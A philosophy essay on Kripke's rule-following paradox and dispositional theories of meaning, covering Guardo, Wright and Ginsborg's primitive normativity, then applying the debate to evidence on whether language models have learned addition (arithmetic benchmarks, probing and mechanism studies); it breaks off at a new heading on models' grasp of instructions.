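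The second premise is less obvious, and Guardo defends it by asking what following a rule involves. Rule-following must be more than regular behaviour, or a well-trained parrot's noises would have meaning. But the rule cannot always be one the speaker has put into words, because she would need further rules to understand those words. Guardo therefore borrows Martin and Heil's definition, that someone follows a rule when a commitment to the rule motivates her action. Suppose a speaker sees a coloured object and says "Carmine!". For a dispositionalist, Guardo argues, the rule is that the word applies correctly when its use accords with certain dispositions. To be motivated by that rule, she would have to be motivated by those dispositions.

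This last step is doubtful. A thirsty man reaches for a glass because he wants water, and water is H₂O, but he doesn't need to know any chemistry. Similarly, a speaker may want to call carmine things "carmine", and her dispositions may give the word that meaning, without her ever thinking about them. Guardo has described the rule as a theorist would, and the speaker need not think of it that way.

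Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, later gives a simpler argument that does not mention motivation. Imagine that someone who is discussing game theory says that analytic philosophers respect Schelling's work. A listener thinks she means Friedrich Schelling, the German idealist, and is surprised. She explains that she meant Thomas Schelling, the economist. She does not form a hypothesis about herself to find this out. Guardo argues:

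1. Speakers know non-inferentially what they mean.
2. If meaning addition consisted in certain dispositions, then someone who knew non-inferentially that she meant addition would also know non-inferentially that she was disposed to give the sum of any two huge numbers.
3. Nobody knows that non-inferentially.
4. So meaning addition does not consist in those dispositions.

Guardo allows that a speaker might know how she would deal with huge numbers, but only by inferring it from how she deals with smaller ones.

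Guardo's second premise needs more support, because a speaker might know without inference that she means addition and yet not know that this state consists in dispositions, if it does. Similarly, a child who sees water in a glass knows without inference that it is there, and the water is H₂O, but she does not know that there is H₂O in the glass. We can explain the child's knowledge, since light from the water reaches her eyes, but the dispositionalist still has to explain how a speaker can be so reliable about a state that consists in dispositions.

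Millikan's point about "we all mean plus" provides part of an explanation. It also applies to Nora's report "By '+' I mean plus", which will be true as long as she uses "+" and "plus" in the same way. But this doesn't explain how the speaker in Guardo's example knows that she meant the economist, because "the economist" is a different expression from "Schelling" and she could have connected it with the wrong man.

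Guardo thinks this argument is very strong against dispositionalism as a theory of the mental state of meaning something by a word. Some dispositionalists, however, want to explain what makes a word refer to something. A parallel argument against them would require some difference between how we know what a word refers to and how we know about speakers' dispositions, and Guardo finds none. We are very confident that "+" refers to addition, and equally confident that speakers' dispositions match addition and not some function like quaddition. Guardo suggests that philosophers such as Blackburn, Dretske and Fodor may have found dispositionalism attractive because they were partly thinking of this second theory. The distinction is useful, but it helps less with dispositional theories that are meant to explain the contents of thoughts.

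Wright agrees that speakers know what they mean without inference, but uses the point against Kripke's sceptic. Suppose I say I saw rain yesterday, and a sceptic asks me to prove it without assuming that I can ever know what I saw. If I mentioned damp ground and weather records, he could explain them away. Wright says this would not show that I never saw anything, because I was entitled simply to remember the rain. Likewise, a speaker can answer Kripke's sceptic by remembering what she meant, unless knowledge of meaning has to be inferential.

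Wright compares knowing what one means with knowing what one intends. A landowner who intends to prosecute all trespassers knows that she intends this without observing herself. Her intention covers countless possible trespassers, although she has not thought about each of them. If to mean addition were to have a general intention of this kind, the intention could cover sums the speaker had never considered, and she could still know about it directly. Wright admits that the ordinary idea of intention may turn out to be incoherent, but sees nothing in the sceptic's argument that counts against it.

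Wright does not think these intentions are dispositions, but they resemble dispositions in that whether the landowner has her intention depends partly on what she would do if someone trespassed. Any theory of meaning has to explain how we can know that we are in such a state without watching what we do. Dispositionalists can readily explain why what a speaker means has consequences for cases she has never considered, but they can only partly explain how she knows what she means. Those who treat meaning as a basic state that nothing else explains have to account for both.

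## Does adding a speaker's sense of what is appropriate repair the account?

Hannah Ginsborg agrees with Kripke that dispositions alone cannot constitute meaning. Salt that fails to dissolve in water has not failed to do what it ought to do, even if it would have dissolved under ideal conditions. But Ginsborg also rejects the view that meaning addition is a basic state that nothing else explains, because it leaves unclear why someone in that state will usually answer 125.

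Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, proposes a position between these two, a form of partial dispositionalism. On this view, to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to have a certain attitude towards each use. Ginsborg does not try to reduce this attitude to dispositions.

### The child who counts by twos

Ginsborg imagines a child who can recite the numerals into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. She reaches 40 and goes on to 42. An adult asks whether she should have said 43.

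If the child had learned to count by twos by doing sums, she could answer that 40 and 2 make 42. But suppose she learned by copying other people who recited "2, 4, 6, 8". She may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", and may have no idea what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. The adult's question may still surprise her, and she may insist that 42 comes next.

The child thinks 42 is the appropriate thing to say after the numbers she has already said, but she doesn't base this on a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity. The idea comes from Kant's account of beauty. As Ginsborg reads Kant, someone who finds a thing beautiful thinks everyone ought to respond to it as she does, although she can't cite a criterion of beauty.

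Ginsborg uses primitive normativity to give a new reply to Kripke's sceptic, who asks both what made it true that a speaker meant addition and why she should now answer 125. Ginsborg denies Kripke's assumption that the speaker has to answer the first question before she can answer the second. Whatever the speaker meant by "+", she can say that 125 fits the way she has used the sign so far, just as the child can say that 42 comes next.

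A mathematician might object that no number comes next until we choose a rule. Ginsborg reports that an online encyclopedia of number sequences lists 637 that contain 2, 4, 6, 8. One consists of the numbers just below and above each Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of 2, such as 3, 7 or 31), and it continues with 30 and 32. If a child went on this way without explanation, we might eventually decide that she was a genius. Ginsborg still holds that 30 is not appropriate in the primitive sense, because this child would need to explain why it fits, while a child who says 10 would not.

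Another child might find 43 just as natural after 40. Ginsborg replies that we have a firm intuition in favour of 42, and that the possibility that others have different intuitions does not undermine it. She compares this to Bernard Williams's point that we can remain committed to giving everyone equal consideration even without a neutral argument that would persuade people who reject it. This will not satisfy a sceptic who wants proof. But Ginsborg is right that Kripke never argues that only a rule could make one continuation more appropriate than another.

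### How the child differs from a parrot

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to say "green" when it sees something green, using only objects that are opaque and inedible. A typical parrot will go on to say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. The training explains why the parrot says "green" and not "grün", but the parrot's natural tendency to group things by colour explains why it applies the word to the apple and the cup.

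Ginsborg thinks training and natural tendencies also explain what the child does. The child finds 42 appropriate because she is naturally disposed to continue in that way, and her sense that it is appropriate does not cause her to say it. She differs from the parrot only in taking her response to be appropriate.

We could describe the child without appealing to primitive normativity. Perhaps she merely feels pleased because she expects the adult to approve, which would make her like the parrot but more sophisticated. Or perhaps she already grasps the rule of adding two but cannot put it into words. Ginsborg does not claim to refute either description, but argues that neither explains how practice could teach a child the rule. If she must grasp the rule before she can count by twos, she cannot learn it by counting. If she has only a disposition like the parrot's, it is hard to see why improving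 it would help her understand what the numbers have in common. Seeing that 42 belongs after 40 is a plausible step between having such a disposition and grasping the rule.

This is a good reason to take the attitude seriously even if we are not worried about Kripke's sceptic, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that grasping a rule is just being able to respond correctly.

Ginsborg (2012), in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, makes a similar comparison using Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" to an assistant, who then brings one. Ginsborg adds that the assistant says "Slab" when he lifts a tarpaulin and finds a slab. A machine could do all this, and so could a hypnotised man who felt compelled to do it. The sound "slab" would then be a reliable sign of a slab, but Ginsborg thinks neither the machine nor the man would mean slab by it, because neither would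 understand it. Adding a disposition to say "Sorry, I meant block" after a closer look would not help. If Ginsborg is right, a disposition to correct oneself is not enough for meaning either.

A dispositionalist could reply that the ordinary assistant regards his word as correct because he infers that it is true from knowing that the thing is a slab and that "slab" means slab. Ginsborg answers that, on the dispositional account, knowing what "slab" means is just being disposed to say "slab" of slabs. Accepting that this thing is a slab is then no different from saying the word. The assistant therefore has nothing to infer, and his regarding the word as correct also amounts to no more than saying it.

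### Ginsborg's definition

For "+", the proposal is as follows:

A speaker means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer "x + y = ?" with the sum and, in doing so, to take her answer to be primitively appropriate in light of her earlier uses of "+".

If the speaker forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57, she has not given the answer she was disposed to give, just as salt that fails to dissolve has not done what it was disposed to do. But she has also not given the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough for us to say that she made a mistake.

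This is a modest reading of the normativity objection. Ginsborg agrees with critics such as Hattiangadi that meaning addition gives a speaker no reason to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. It only lets us describe the speaker's answers as correct or incorrect.

Ginsborg uses appropriateness to explain correctness, so her account would be circular if finding an answer appropriate already meant finding it correct. She therefore says that a child who finds 42 appropriate need not think that a second child who says 43 has made a mistake. As far as the first child knows, the second may be saying numbers at random. The first child thinks only that 43 lacks the appropriateness that 42 has. To call 43 a mistake, the first child would have to assume something more, such as that the second is also disposed to find 42 appropriate.

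A speaker could also find a wrong answer appropriate. Suppose someone has only met sums of numbers below 57, and she is disposed to answer 5 to 68 + 57 and to find that answer appropriate. On Ginsborg's account she means quaddition, so 5 is correct and 125 would be a mistake. But 5 is still not the answer she ought to give in the primitive sense, even though she finds it appropriate, because 125 is the answer that fits her earlier uses.

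### Does the attitude help with finitude and error?

Ginsborg's 2011 paper assumes that dispositionalists can answer the finitude and error objections, and adds the attitude only to deal with normativity.

Ginsborg says that the speaker has infinitely many dispositions, one for each possible sum, and is disposed to regard each answer as appropriate. But nobody can answer a sum with ten billion digits, so the speaker has no answer to regard as appropriate. The appropriateness condition applies only to answers she would give, and those fit the redefined quaddition as well as they fit addition. Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, also objects that Ginsborg relies on an inadequate response to the finitude objection.

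Ginsborg could appeal instead to what is in fact appropriate. Perhaps the sum fits a speaker's past uses even when the numbers are too large for her to add, much as 42 fits after 40 even if nobody says it. This would distinguish addition from the redefined quaddition. But Ginsborg's definition mentions only what the speaker takes to be appropriate. If it required the speaker's answers to be appropriate in fact, the speaker who says 5 to 68 + 57 could not mean quaddition. Ginsborg could let the facts about appropriateness decide only the cases that dispositions leave open. Those facts would then have the role that David Lewis gave to naturalness, and a sceptic who doubts that adding is more natural than quadding would doubt them too.

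The attitude does little to solve the error objection because it usually accompanies mistakes too. Someone who hurriedly answers 115 to 68 + 57 normally thinks at the time that 115 is right, so the privileging problem remains. The adder who never carries still means ⊞ on this account, since she finds 28 an appropriate answer to 19 + 19.

### Which earlier uses count?

Alexander Miller raises three problems for the idea that an answer can fit a speaker's earlier uses regardless of what she meant by them. Miller (2024) notes in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* that Ginsborg counts all the uses a speaker has observed, including those of her parents and teachers.

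First, nobody remembers more than a small part of their past use of "+". Miller invites readers to list their uses of it in the past day without saying what they meant by it. He argues that a speaker with no beliefs about her earlier uses can hardly know what would fit them. This requirement seems too demanding. A reader can often tell that a sentence doesn't sound like a certain novelist without recalling any of the novelist's sentences. Similarly, a speaker's earlier uses may shape her sense of what fits without her remembering them. But Ginsborg would then have to explain how the speaker takes her answer to fit those uses in particular.

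Miller's second problem is that no two people have the same history, so if what each should answer depends on her own past, it is puzzling that both should answer 125. But different histories can support the same continuation. For example, two children who have seen different green things can both be right to group a green spoon with the things they have seen.

Past mistakes are harder for Ginsborg's account to handle. A real child who counts by twos might have said 12, 14, 15, 16 on the way to 40. Miller doubts that 42 can fit both this series and the one without the 15. If Ginsborg sets the 15 aside as a mistake, Miller argues, she is judging the series by what the child means, which she wanted to avoid.

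Ginsborg could reply that 15 did not fit the numbers before it, in the primitive sense in which 42 does fit the numbers before it. That reply seems good for one stray number, but it works less well for the adder who never carries. Her own past answers all follow ⊞, so they make 115 a natural answer to 68 + 57, but the sums she watched her teachers do make 125 the natural answer. We would like to give her teachers' sums more weight because she was trying to learn what they meant by "+", but Ginsborg cannot appeal to that here.

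### From fitting to being correct

Verheggen argues that the main problem with Ginsborg's account is that it doesn't explain how words can have conditions of correct use at all. The child finds 42 appropriate but has no idea yet that another number would be incorrect, whereas somebody who understands a word grasps the contrast between correct and incorrect uses. Verheggen asks how a speaker gets from finding a use appropriate to grasping that contrast. She agrees that meaning requires normative attitudes, but thinks they must be attitudes about correct use in the full sense, so they cannot explain meaning without presupposing it.

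Ginsborg's 2011 paper answers that a response is incorrect when it differs from the one the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. But someone who usually ends her letters "Warmly", and feels that this is fitting, might one day absent-mindedly write "Best wishes". Her response differs from the one she was disposed to regard as appropriate, yet it is not incorrect. So Verheggen's objection seems right, at least until Ginsborg says what distinguishes the letter-writer from the speaker who answers 115.

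Haddock (2012), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, questions Ginsborg's claims to avoid the sceptic's regress and to make sense of the idea that meaning is normative. In the regress, the sceptic asks what the words of each instruction meant. Ginsborg avoids this by not appealing to an instruction. The child does not follow a rule that tells her to go on appropriately, so the sceptic cannot ask whether she used to mean something else by "appropriate". For the same reason, Ginsborg denies that the child says 42 because it is the same as what she was doing before. That would give her a rule to do the same, and the sceptic could ask what she meant by "same".

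A drawback of this account is that the speaker has less to offer as a justification. She can say that 125 fits, but she cannot cite what she meant as her reason. Haddock discusses the connection between meaning and justification, and Miller argued in 2019 that Ginsborg is wrong to deny that a speaker's understanding guides her use of a word. Ginsborg replies to this kind of criticism that guidance is part of a philosopher's theory of meaning, not of the ordinary idea. This is reasonable for words like "red", which Wright also thinks we use without such guidance. It is less convincing for long sums, since a speaker who works through the columns does seem to be following instructions.

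### Speakers who know the rule

The account is most persuasive for people who cannot state the rule they follow. Suppose a logician announces that "\*" will stand for quaddition. Asked for 68 \* 57, she answers 5. She means quaddition by the sign, but she gives 5 because her definition requires it, not because she finds it a natural continuation of her earlier answers.

Ginsborg acknowledges this exception in a note. She says that in this case, meaning quaddition consists in having made the stipulation and perhaps being disposed to follow it. Her account is meant to cover only words that we can learn the way children learn their first language.

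But definitions are common outside logic. An accountant may apply the legal definition of "deductible expense" correctly while finding many of the results strange. If the accountant can mean something by the term without finding each use primitively appropriate, that attitude may not be what gives words their meaning in simpler cases either.

Ginsborg has the fairly good reply that definitions are made of other words. The logician could not have introduced "\*" without understanding "less than" and "otherwise", and Ginsborg holds that our grasp of explicit rules depends on finding some responses appropriate without a rule. She also thinks that an adult who knows the rule for counting by twos can still see 42 as fitting, the way the child does. Her reply makes primitive normativity a foundation for meaning, but not something that accompanies every meaningful use of a word.

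### Is the attitude safe from the sceptic?

A foundation of this kind has to withstand the sceptic's doubts itself. Hossein Khani (2023), in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein and Ginsborg’s Reductive Dispositionalism*, presents Ginsborg with a dilemma about the sense of appropriateness:

- If it is a purely natural feature of how creatures respond, we have no reason to deny it to parrots. Birds also choose suitable branches and tell them apart from unsuitable ones.
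- If it is an attitude with content, like a belief, then Ginsborg has assumed the kind of fact that Kripke's sceptic doubts, and her account is no longer reductive.

Hossein Khani supports this with an argument from Donald Davidson, who held that a creature has the concept of a cat only if it understands that it could apply the concept wrongly. Being able to tell cats from other things is not enough, and neither is being trained out of wrong responses, since the training may only improve the creature's dispositions. If Davidson is right, the child needs the idea of a mistake before she has any concepts, and her sense that 42 fits does not give her that idea.

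Ginsborg accepts the second option. She describes her account as only partly reductive and says it requires at least one basic attitude with content, that of taking a response to be appropriate. Because she already concedes this, the more serious question is whether she may take that attitude for granted while the sceptic doubts all the others. She thinks she may, because we learn "green" and "plus" by applying a word to examples and then going on to new cases, and we don't seem to acquire the concept of appropriateness that way.

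This shows at most that one way of raising the doubt fails. The sceptic can still ask what makes it true that the child regards 42 as appropriate rather than merely feeling comfortable saying it. Ginsborg has no further fact to cite, so on this point she is in the same position as philosophers who say it is a basic fact that someone means addition.

Miller drew a similar conclusion in 2019, arguing that the account threatens to collapse into one of the two views it was meant to avoid. He also saw no reason to prefer it to the views of John McDowell and Barry Stroud, who hold that nothing more basic explains facts about meaning. But Ginsborg's account has one advantage over theirs. She takes a single attitude as basic for every word and uses dispositions to explain why one word means green and another means plus. If meaning is basic, each of these meanings is a separate fact with no further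 explanation. This advantage depends on dispositions determining what each word means, so Ginsborg must answer the finitude and error objections herself.

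## Do tests of arithmetic show whether a language model has learned a general rule?

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which words, parts of words or digits are likely to come next. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Like the speaker in Kripke's example, the model has learned from only finitely many sums. If it answers 125 to 68 + 57, it may have learned to add, or it may have learned something that gives the same answers as addition only on sums like those in its training text.

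Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, use Kripke's argument to criticise the way researchers usually test language models. They argue that no finite set of right answers shows that a model has acquired a rule, even if the questions are unfamiliar. A dispositionalist could reply that training gives a model a disposition to respond to new sums, not just a record of old ones. They answer that we would still have to know whether it was a disposition to add or to quadd.

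This answer turns a question about what meaning consists in into one about how we could know. On a dispositional account, what someone means depends on which disposition they have, whether or not anybody can tell. With a model, we can also find out a lot about which disposition it has. Its weights normally stay the same while people use it, so researchers can give it as many sums as they like without its learning from them or getting tired. Each sum must fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

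### Following a supplied rule

Barman and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 214 pairs of school word problems. In their example, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is $3,485.

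Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when asked to solve the second problem directly, getting 91.6 and 90.2 percent right. When they had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9 and 72.0 percent right. When the largest number in each problem was raised to 13 digits, these scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent.

The second drop seems to come from calculating with long numbers rather than from getting the formula wrong. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 problems, and solved 181 of them with ordinary numbers but only 90 with 13-digit ones. When the researchers listed the same quantities and did not ask it to use a formula, it did little better on the long numbers, at 45.3 percent.

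In a separate test, Barman and colleagues gave five models an explicit rule for addition. At each step the model records the digits not yet added, the carry and the answer so far. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, writes 2, carries 1 and is left with 9 and 1. It then adds those and the carry to get 11, writes 1 in front of the 2 and carries 1 again. No digits remain, so it puts the last carry in front and gets 112. The researchers used 100 pairs of numbers at each length from 5 to 35 digits, and switched off the mode in which Qwen models reason at length before answering.

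Qwen3-32B gave the right sum 90 percent of the time at 5 digits and 39 percent at 35 digits. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 percent to zero over the same range. The recorded stages were correct less often than the answers. At 5 digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct record of applying the rule. That figure is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper appears to report no correct records. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, for example, the model filled its partial answer with zeros, then gave the correct sum, 96,460.

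So the right answers often didn't come from the supplied rule. But the model may still have been adding, just as a person told to use an unfamiliar textbook method might do the sum her usual way and write out the textbook steps badly. The rule also helped a little with long numbers. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B scored 26 percent when asked only for the sum and 14 percent when asked to work step by step in its own way. *Comprehension Without Competence* describes a similar gap in other tasks, where models state correct principles but do not reliably apply them, and attributes it to failures in carrying out the computation rather than missing knowledge.

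### Length, order and unfamiliar symbols

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, looked for three signs that a model applies a general rule: its accuracy never rises as the numbers get longer, it does equally well on A + B and B + A, and it can still add when other symbols replace the digits. They tested 12 models from 2024 and early 2025 on numbers of up to 20 digits, and concluded that the models match patterns instead of applying a rule.

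Many models did worse on numbers of 4 to 6 digits than on numbers of 8 to 10 digits, which is hard to explain if they applied one method throughout. The results on order are weaker evidence. Some models got A + B right and B + A wrong for as many as a fifth of the pairs, but anyone who makes occasional slips would also sometimes get only one order right. When the researchers asked for each sum ten times, with some randomness in the model's output, Llama 3.1 8B's results for the two orders differed in at least five attempts for 3,232 of 50,000 pairs, and in all ten for only 6.

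Replacing the digits had the largest effect, reducing the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 99.81 percent to 7.51 percent. This is a serious weakness, but someone who can add in Arabic numerals and not in Roman ones still means addition by "+". Qwen2.5-7B provides clearer evidence against a single general ability. After extra training on sums in the new symbols, it got 30.66 percent of those right and none of the ordinary ones, although it may have begun to answer everything in the new symbols. *Semantic Deception* (2025), which also tests addition in unfamiliar symbols, notes that earlier research supports both generalization and memorization.

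### Long sums in late 2026

The models in these tests are much less capable than the best now available. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave newer models 20 sums at each of five lengths on 31 October 2026. All the models in the table could reason in writing before answering.

| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits (60 sums) | 300 digits (20 sums) | 1,000 digits (20 sums) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 |
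| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 |

The three leading models made no mistakes up to 100 digits, well beyond the length at which Qwen3-32B got most sums wrong. Few people could do as well with pencil and paper. At 1,000 digits, eight of Gemini's 11 failures were replies that reached the length limit. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made errors, they gave complete answers with between 1 and 637 wrong digits. The models relied on written working, so these scores don't measure what they could add in a single step. A model that calls a calculator can get all such sums right, but Mohsenvand points out that the computation then takes place outside the network.

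### Would a perfect score answer the sceptic?

Kripke's plus/quus argument does not predict any mistakes in arithmetic. His sceptic allows that the speaker's past answers were all correct, and asks what made them answers about addition. So Barman and colleagues seem wrong to say the problem predicts a collapse in accuracy on longer sums.

Even if a model gave the right sum for every pair of numbers that fits in its context window, its answers would be consistent with both addition and a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for longer numbers. Kripke's argument would therefore still apply to a model that made no mistakes on these sums.

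The same applies to the tests that Barman and colleagues recommend. A model that recorded every stage correctly up to 35 digits could do something else at 36, and the sceptic could ask what "carry" meant in the rule it received. Barman and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that even training a model on every step of a procedure leaves open how the procedure should continue.

Arithmetic tests help show which function a model's answers fit in the cases it can handle, and how it arrives at those answers. A dispositionalist needs to know this before deciding which of the model's dispositions matter.

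### How models compute sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama3-8B, as they did short calculations such as 226 − 68. These models pass their input through a series of layers, each with thousands of units called neurons. The researchers replaced the activity of one part at a time with activity from a different calculation to find which parts affected the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most correct answers.

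Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range a more likely answer. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. No single neuron picked out 158, but their combined effects made it the most likely answer. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit that pattern fell from about 95 percent to 66 percent on average. They describe the model's method as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers. They add that they defined the patterns themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

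Carrying makes longer sums difficult for models because they write the first digit of an answer first, but carries come from the right. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models deal with this by looking one column ahead. For 147 + 291, the tens column adds up to 13, so the model can add 1 to the hundreds. For 145 + 256, the tens column adds up to 9, and only the ones column shows that the answer begins with 4 and not 3. Models tend to fail on sums like this, where one column of lookahead is not enough.

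*How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces carrying to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. Each head handles carries of a different length, and the model does poorly on long sums because no head covers the whole sequence. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) also reports that a small model, Gemma-2-2b, did not learn a general rule for numbers of different lengths.

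Other studies found something closer to the school method. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), Yan trained probes, simple programs that predict a chosen quantity from a model's internal activity. The early layers of a Llama model contained information about how the sum was laid out, and the middle layers contained column totals and carries.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, used probes to explain errors. They gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the totals of the columns to the right of a given column, starting with the nearest, the carry into that column is

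carry = Φ rounded down, where Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal activity varies smoothly with Φ, as if the model estimated Φ and then rounded it down. They attribute its mistakes to noise in the estimate. If Φ is 0.98, a small disturbance can push the estimate past 1, and the model then carries 1 when it should carry 0. Probes could often recover the correct digit even when the model gave a wrong one.

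A probe can find information that a model does not use, so its findings are not enough to show that the model had the right answer and something blocked it, which is how Martin and Heil explain human mistakes. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read carries from the activity of Olmo-3-7B, then tried to reverse them. If the model was using what the probes found, the answer should have changed in one column only. One method produced this change in 12.5 percent of 64 cases for the fully trained model, and another never did. Dalton notes that the methods may be at fault, so the result does not show that the model ignores the information.

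### A different rule or a limit on the same one?

When a model fails on long sums, it may be following a rule other than addition, or it may be adding and reaching a limit. Barman and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by how accuracy declines. A system that follows the rule should get worse gradually as memory and precision run short, but they find a sudden collapse. They trained a small model, SmolLM-135M, on numbers of up to 6 digits. It got 94.67 percent of sums right with numbers in that range, 15.85 percent with 7 or 8 digits, and none with 9 or 10.

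However, a sudden collapse in accuracy is not good evidence that a model has learned a different rule. Handfield and Bird's pocket calculator fails completely at eleven digits, but we don't say that it was computing some other function. Barman and colleagues point out that longer sums test both whether a model can represent longer numerals and whether it can add them.

One of Barman and colleagues' experiments suggests that representation accounts for part of the collapse. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits, and it then got every sum with 21 to 24 digits wrong. They trained another copy with extra information about which column each digit belonged to, but none about carrying. This copy got 72.85 percent right at 21 or 22 digits and 34.20 percent at 23 or 24. Help with lining up the columns improved the answers so much that a large part of the original failure was probably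 not a failure to add them. Barman and colleagues say instead that the extra information influences which rule the model learns from its examples. This reading also fits the experiment, since the copy had the information during training as well as in the test.

The kind of error a model makes can be more revealing than how suddenly it fails. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025. Between 63 and 92 percent of their errors were of two kinds. Either the model shifted one number out of line with the other, or it got a close carry wrong, by carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. The close-carry errors largely fit the assumption that the model has the same small chance p of a slip each time. The chance of getting through n close carries without a slip is then

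(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of an error at each close carry, is 1 percent, a model gets all 10 right about 90 percent of the time in a sum with 10 close carries, but all 50 right only about 61 percent of the time in a sum with 50. This is enough to explain why it does worse on long sums, without supposing that it changes rule at some length. It also fits the noisy estimate that Wen and colleagues describe, since a small disturbance can change the result of a close carry. This is good evidence that these models use one method but are limited in how well they can carry it out.

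The one-column lookahead looks more like a different rule. If a model always assumed that a column adding up to 9 would not produce a carry, its answers would fit a definite function other than addition, just as the answers of the adder who never carries fit ⊞. Yet regular errors can also come from losing track. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a counting test in which gemini-3.7-flash became unreliable on long lists. In one version, 32 of its 47 errors on these lists were exactly 100 too low. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and it may have lost a hundred somewhere in its working. That is a simpler explanation than a function, much like quaddition, that subtracts 100 from large counts.

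The evidence therefore supports different conclusions for different models, and for the same model depending on whether it writes out its working. It also cannot by itself settle whether a model has learned a general rule. To call a missed carry a slip, we have to compare the model's answer with addition rather than with the function that its actual answers fit. A researcher who says that a model "really" adds but runs out of room therefore faces the privileging problem too.

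### Does the mechanism settle plus against quus?

If behaviour doesn't settle which rule a model has learned, looking inside the model might. Barman and colleagues cite the bag of heuristics found in Llama3-8B to support their view that models have not acquired the rule. But a rule is different from a method of calculation. One person adds in columns, another uses an abacus, and most of us simply remember that 7 and 5 make 12, yet we all mean addition. If a collection of heuristics gave the correct sum for every pair of numbers, its method would not count against its computing addition. The heuristics in Llama3-8B matter because they sometimes give wrong answers.

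If we know a model's mechanism, we can still sometimes work out what it would do in cases nobody has tested. Mohsenvand gives an example. In Sketchpad, a small model receives only three cells of a sheet at a time. For addition, these cells hold a carry and one digit from each number. The carry cell has 2 possible contents and each digit cell has 11, counting blanks, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 cases. A conventional program moves the model's view from column to column but doesn't compute any digits. Mohsenvand proves that the system gives the right sum at every length if the model is right in all 242 cases, and checks every case.

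Mohsenvand also proves that this works only because each step is independent of the earlier ones. When a model can read its previous steps, as it does when it reasons in writing, no finite set of tests is enough, because for any such set there is a possible model that passes every test and then goes wrong on a longer calculation. This is close to a mathematical version of the sceptic's quaddition example.

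Sketchpad resembles Tennant's proposal that we credit a speaker with addition because of how she handles single columns. It also avoids the combination problem, since the conventional program puts the steps in order. But this means that only the network and the program together add long numbers.

Even here, the sceptic can reply that the proof assumes the network always gives the same output for the same three cells and the program never runs out of sheet. Any real computer will wear out before it has added all the numbers. As with Stabler's wire, we could not tell from its physics whether that counted as a breakdown. For Sketchpad, we can appeal to its designer, who wrote down the correct output for each case and meant the machine to add.

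Nobody specified how an ordinary language model should add, but we could say that training set the standard by keeping the weights that predicted text well, much as natural selection does on Millikan's theory. A missed carry would then be a failure in some sense, because carrying correctly helped the model to predict the sums in its training text. But sums too long to occur in that text had no effect on which weights training kept. Boghossian made the same point about natural selection and numbers beyond human reach. To say that training favoured addition over a version of quaddition that differs from it only on those longer sums, we would need Millikan's further premise that addition is objectively the simpler function.

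## Could a language model's dispositions count as its grasp of an instruction?

If a developer writes "do not give medical dosages" at the start of a conversation, a language model will usually withhold them. A dispositionalist could say that the model grasps the instruction because it is disposed to respond this way. Kripke's 1982 book includes an argument about machines that bears on this suggestion.

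### Kripke's argument about machines

Suppose a speaker tries to answer the sceptic by building a machine that adds. She says she uses "+" to mean the function the machine computes. Kripke replies that this depends on what "the machine" is. If it is a program written on paper, it consists of symbols, and the sceptic can ask what those symbols mean.

A physical adding machine can take in only finitely many numbers, so its behaviour fits addition and infinitely many other functions. When a wire melts or a gear slips, it may also give an answer that its designer regards as wrong. But another designer might have wanted the gear to slip at that point, and then the same machine would be working perfectly. Only the designer's intention makes the slip a malfunction. We therefore cannot use the machine to explain what its designer means, because we have to know that before we can say what the machine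 should do.

### What changes when nobody designs the behaviour?

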